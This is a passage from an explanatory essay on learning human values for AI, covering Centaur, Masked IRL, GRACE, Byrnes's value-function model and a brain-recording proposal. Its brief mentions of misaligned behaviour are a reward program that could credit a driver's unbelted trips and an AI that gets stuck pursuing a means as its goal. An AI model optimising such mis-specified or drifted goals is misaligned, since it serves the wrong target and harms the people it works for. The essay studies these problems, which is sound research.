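One system can use both, and developers already build a crude version when they put a scoring head and the Bradley–Terry formula on top of a language model. More ambitious designs keep one predictive model and add explicit structure: a readable theory of how people choose, a reward function that a language model helps to write, a separate part that scores the model's concepts, or recordings from the brain. None of these removes the identifiability problem. They differ in where the missing normative assumption goes and how easily people can inspect it.

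### A predictor trained on ten million choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a model that predicts what people do in psychology experiments. The researchers wrote out 160 experiments as text, covering 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. A typical entry contains instructions to win points from two slot machines, followed by each choice and its payoff. Centaur is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with a few extra parameters, which they trained to predict the human responses.

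Centaur assigned an average probability of 64% to the choices of people who weren't in its training data (the geometric average, calculated from its published score). Llama without the extra training assigned 56%, and the specialised models that psychologists use for each task assigned 57%. Centaur predicted choices better than the specialised models in all but one experiment.

It also did well on some new tasks. Its training had included games with two slot machines and with more than three, but not with exactly three. On games with three, it gave people's choices an average probability of 66%, while the specialised model gave them 38%, little better than guessing. On logic problems, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training, the figure was only 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

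Centaur has no component designed to represent values. In many of the experiments in its training data, the instructions give participants a goal, such as winning points, so the goal doesn't have to be inferred. That could make the data useful for the separate-layer design. Shah and colleagues inferred rewards best when they learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, and these experiments are nearly a large collection of such tasks. But designers would have to assume that people make the same mistakes on the road as in the laboratory, and that participants adopt the experimenter's goal. The second assumption is normative, and it is false for a bored participant who presses keys at random to finish early.

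### From Centaur to a readable rule

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to find a theory that people can read. In one experiment, participants chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, who varied in reliability, had rated each one positively.

1. The researchers asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the choices. One of its suggestions was that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties.
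2. They turned this into a formula and measured its fit with the Akaike information criterion, which penalises both poor predictions and extra parameters, so lower is better. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5.
3. They looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula didn't. In all of these, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it.
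4. They replaced the tie-break with a weighted average of the two strategies. The new formula scored 71.7, as good as Centaur.

This is a good way to get a short description of a policy out of a large network, but it doesn't separate what people want from the errors they make. Someone who counts ratings and partly ignores the best expert may be making a mistake or saving effort on a choice that hardly matters, and the formula fits equally well either way. The identifiability problem remains, but it now concerns a formula short enough for people to argue about instead of a network with 70 billion parameters.

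### Prediction and simulation

Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that a model can predict each choice well from a person's earlier choices and still behave unlike a person when it runs by itself. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, until the two swap halfway through the game. A model that always expects people to repeat their last choice will be right on most turns, but when it plays alone, it never switches machines.

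Centaur had a milder form of this problem. It predicted choices in the game better than Llama did, but it adapted less when it played by itself, and in some runs it never adapted at all. The choices here came from a simulated learner rather than from people. The other two tests used human data:

- People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but showed no such difference when it played alone.
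- In a card-sorting test from outside its training data, it predicted people less well than a specialised model did, and made many more errors than people when it played alone.

The first of these results seems to conflict with an earlier finding by Binz and colleagues. On the same exploration task, Centaur scored about as many points as people (an average of 54.1, compared with 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. Both results can be true, since two players can earn the same total with different patterns of choices. The pattern matters for value learning because an AI that designs a car has to forecast years of trips in a vehicle nobody has driven, with no earlier choices to check the forecast against.

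Critics also doubt that Centaur resembles a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people usually remember about seven, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025). Orr, Cranford and colleagues call Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms (*Not Even Wrong*, 2025). They argue that the same method would fit data that no theory of human memory allows, such as people remembering long lists better than short ones. They note that nobody has given human participants the text versions of the experiments that Centaur reads.

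Orr and colleagues add that the model has 7,000 parameters for every choice in the data. This overstates how freely it could fit the data, because training adjusted only a set of added parameters equal to 0.15% of the total, or about ten per choice. Their main objection, which is stronger, is that if a method can fit any regular behaviour, a good fit is little evidence that its internal variables correspond to a person's.

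Research by Ding and Liu suggested that Centaur was mostly good at memorising patterns. A researcher quoted in Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking* said that Ding and Liu's tests covered only four tasks and so didn't refute the broader programme, but thought they had shifted the burden of proof.

### Language models that narrow the search

A second kind of design keeps IRL and uses a language model for the common sense that IRL lacks. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) tested this on a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. If the laptop is always next to the person in the demonstrations, a reward for avoiding the laptop fits them as well as a reward for avoiding the person.

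The robot receives an instruction with each demonstration, such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o reads it and marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant. Training then minimises

IRL loss + λ × average of Σ | r(scene with number j changed) − r(scene) |

where the sum runs over the numbers marked irrelevant and λ sets the weight of the second term. If the person's position is irrelevant, a reward for avoiding the person changes whenever that position changes, so it incurs a penalty.

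Instructions can be ambiguous too. When someone says only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path to infer what the arm was avoiding. Its suggestions included the right instruction 76.4% of the time.

The simulations tested how well the learned reward predicted which of two movements a person would prefer. Masked IRL did up to 15% better than an earlier method that also used language, and the earlier method needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. The researchers also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real arm. When the robot chose the movement with the highest learned reward, it lost 44.8% less of the true reward than with the earlier method. With perfect relevance marks, it lost 59.4% less.

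Here an explicit reward network represents the values, and the Boltzmann rule is still the rationality model. The language model rules out some rewards that fit by coincidence, but it doesn't help distinguish a person who wants to avoid the laptop from one who steers around it by mistake.

It does supply a normative assumption, that people care about what they mention. This assumption can fail when something is too obvious to mention. For "Stay away from the laptop", the correct marks in the paper include the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop but not the angle of the hand, so the robot learns to ignore how far it tilts its mug of coffee. Someone who gives this instruction probably cares about the angle too, because the coffee could spill on the laptop. The simulated instructions were based on the same features as the simulated preferences, so the tests couldn't measure how often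 people leave out something important.

### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) goes further and has a language model write the whole reward function as a Python program. The model receives no description of the task.

1. The language model sees examples of expert behaviour and random behaviour, and writes several programs that should score the expert's states higher.
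2. The system tests the programs and shows the language model the states they scored badly. The language model revises the code, and the system keeps the best versions.
3. If necessary, an AI trains on the best program. Its attempts become new examples of non-expert behaviour, and the search continues.

The researchers tested this on maze puzzles, with eight expert examples per task. They compared it with training on the true reward and with GAIL, an imitation method that trains a neural network to recognise expert behaviour. GAIL had 2,000 examples per task. The table shows how often the trained AI succeeded.

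| Task | True reward | GRACE | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 100% | 35% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| Open the matching door | 79% | 35% | 20% |
| One reward function for many tasks | 95% | 92% | 31% |

The programs separated expert from random behaviour perfectly on every maze task, but on the matching-door task, an AI trained with the program's reward succeeded less than half as often as one trained with the true reward. The program may have rewarded the right thing but given too little guidance along the way, a problem the researchers found and fixed in the two-door task. Either way, its perfect score on recorded behaviour did not make it a good target for training. The researchers wrote the matching-door puzzle themselves, so the language model couldn't have seen it in public code.

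GRACE also worked on simulated robots, though it did worse than GAIL with 200 examples when the robot was humanoid. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models struggle with long lists of numbers, and expect neural networks to remain better for raw images.

The experts in the mazes were programs that solve them optimally, so GRACE had no errors to separate from preferences. If the expert were the careless driver, GRACE might write a program that gives a point for every trip without a seat belt, which would be a Python version of Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair. A language model's general knowledge might lead it to reward arriving alive instead, but the search would then favour whichever program gave the driver's recorded behaviour a higher score. The advantage of code is that an engineer could read the line about seat belts and delete it, supplying the normative assumption after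 seeing where the program needs one.

### A value function beside the world model

Byrnes's account of the brain suggests a third design. As Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* explains, it divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which models the world, makes plans and predicts how well they'll work, and a steering subsystem, which trains the learning subsystem. The learning subsystem includes a *value function*, which uses the world model's latent variables to score how promising a situation or plan is. The same view of a student at a desk could therefore score differently depending on whether the world model represents it as "differentiating both sides of the equation" or "writing funny symbols".

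Rewards from the steering subsystem adjust these scores. The simplest rule of this kind is

new V(z) = V(z) + α × [ r + γ × V(z′) − V(z) ]

where z stands for the latent variables now, z′ for those a moment later, r for the reward, γ for the discount factor and α for the speed of learning. Suppose a driver without a seat belt has a near miss that feels like −10. If both values start at 0 and α is 0.1, the value of the situation falls to −1. But the situation includes a back road, a missing belt and another driver's bad turn. If most of the blame goes to the back road, the driver will take a different route next time and still not wear a belt.

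Engineers could give an AI the same structure. The value function would carry the AI's values, and the world model would only predict. The value function would resemble a reward model's scoring head, except that it would keep learning as the AI acts. Engineers would have to choose the rewards, and if these came from the driver's approval, Wentworth's worry about approval would apply to this design too. Learned values also mix means with ends. In one of Byrnes's examples, someone puts on their shoes to go and buy candy, and after enough trips the shoes become motivating by themselves. This is harmless in a person who still wants the candy, but Marklund and colleagues showed that an AI that pursues such a mixture as its goal can get stuck pursuing the means.

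### Does the mind hold values or an estimate of them?

Byrnes and Wentworth discussed this structure in the comments on Wentworth's essay *What Is the Alignment Problem*. Wentworth thinks the brain treats its rewards as evidence about values. It builds a model of where rewards come from, in which values are a latent variable. On this view, someone can expect heroin to feel wonderful and still not value it, because the model can attribute the reward to the drug's effect on the brain.

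Byrnes objected that some part of the brain has to drive decisions directly, so that giving a plan a high score and carrying it out are almost the same thing. Byrnes asked how the brain would know which variable to use if that part were a latent variable in the world model, and what would happen if the world model had no such variable. Byrnes puts the world model in the cortex and the value function in the striatum, a region deeper in the brain. An adult's world model may also include a representation of the value function, but this representation is distinct from the value function itself, just as a mental image of an arm is distinct from the arm.

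The objection partly persuaded Wentworth. People sometimes knowingly act against their values, so neither values nor an estimate of them can directly drive decisions. Wentworth now guesses that the brain has some built-in structure for modelling values, but doesn't know the details. He still holds that the mind contains only an estimate of its values. As with any latent variable, the true value isn't stored in the mind and may not exist.

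Byrnes and Wentworth also disagree about what counts as a value. Someone who stays in bed after the alarm, and will have to walk to work in the rain, clearly wants to stay there, but Byrnes expects that they would deny that it accords with their values. On this view, we value something if both the thing and the thought of ourselves doing it motivate us. Byrnes wouldn't mind an AI stopping an itch instead of scratching it, but would object if it removed the wish to have children. Wentworth counts scratching an itch as a value, though a minor one.

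If engineers could read the driver's value function as Byrnes describes it, they would find what makes the driver set off without a seat belt, including the appeal of not bothering. They would still need a rule for what counts as a value. Byrnes's self-image test is one candidate, and it is a normative assumption similar to Armstrong's suggestion about the stories people tell about themselves. If Wentworth is right, engineers who found the driver's estimate would also have to allow that it could be wrong.

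Wentworth's view predicts that few apparent changes in values are real. Most should be corrections, as when someone realises that they never really wanted to be a lawyer. Wentworth admits that this is hard to check because most people don't keep track of the difference.

### Separating values with brain signals

A fourth proposal, which its author calls "shower thoughts", is to model everything that values affect and then use brain recordings to separate out the values.

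1. Collect data on four effects of a person's values: their emotional responses, the feedback they give, what they consider important, and the situations they consider ideal.
2. Train a language model to predict these data. It will learn much else besides values.
3. Give the model recordings of the person's brain activity. Check that its predictions improve, and that changing the recordings changes its output as expected.

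The plan relies on a conjecture that any system that models all the effects of a person's values must also model the values. The author sketches a proof from the control theory principle that anything that regulates a quantity must contain a model of it, and infers that anything that satisfies a person's values must contain a model of those values. But a car that won't start until the driver buckles up serves the driver's wish to stay alive, and contains no model of that wish. The indifferent pair is a more general problem for the conjecture, since it reproduces everything a person says and does without attributing any values to that person.

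The author doesn't defend the list of four effects either. All four are reactions or statements, so a variable for what the person would say about their values might predict these effects as well as the values themselves do. The second step is the most plausible, because language models already predict such statements fairly well.

As with a probe, better predictions in the third step would show only that the recordings contain relevant information. For example, a recording that revealed a craving would help predict what Bob says about cigarettes. Checking that the output changes "as expected" is more demanding, but it hides a normative assumption, because somebody has to decide what to expect. If we expect Bob to praise smoking when the signal for a value is stronger, we have already decided that his craving is a value.

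Centaur provides some evidence that the third step is technically possible. Binz and colleagues predicted brain scans of 94 people making choices in an experiment more accurately from Centaur's internal activations than from Llama's. Training on behaviour had made the activations more like brain activity, even though the training data included no scans. But the scans reflect everything involved in a choice, such as attention, memory and surprise, so the match doesn't show which part of the activity represents what a person wants.

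Researchers could test the proposal by scanning people while they make choices they later regret and choices they stand by. If a signal tracked the option people later endorse, even when they chose a different one at the time, it would be a better candidate for a value than anything inferred from behaviour alone. The researchers would still be assuming that people's later judgement is the right one.
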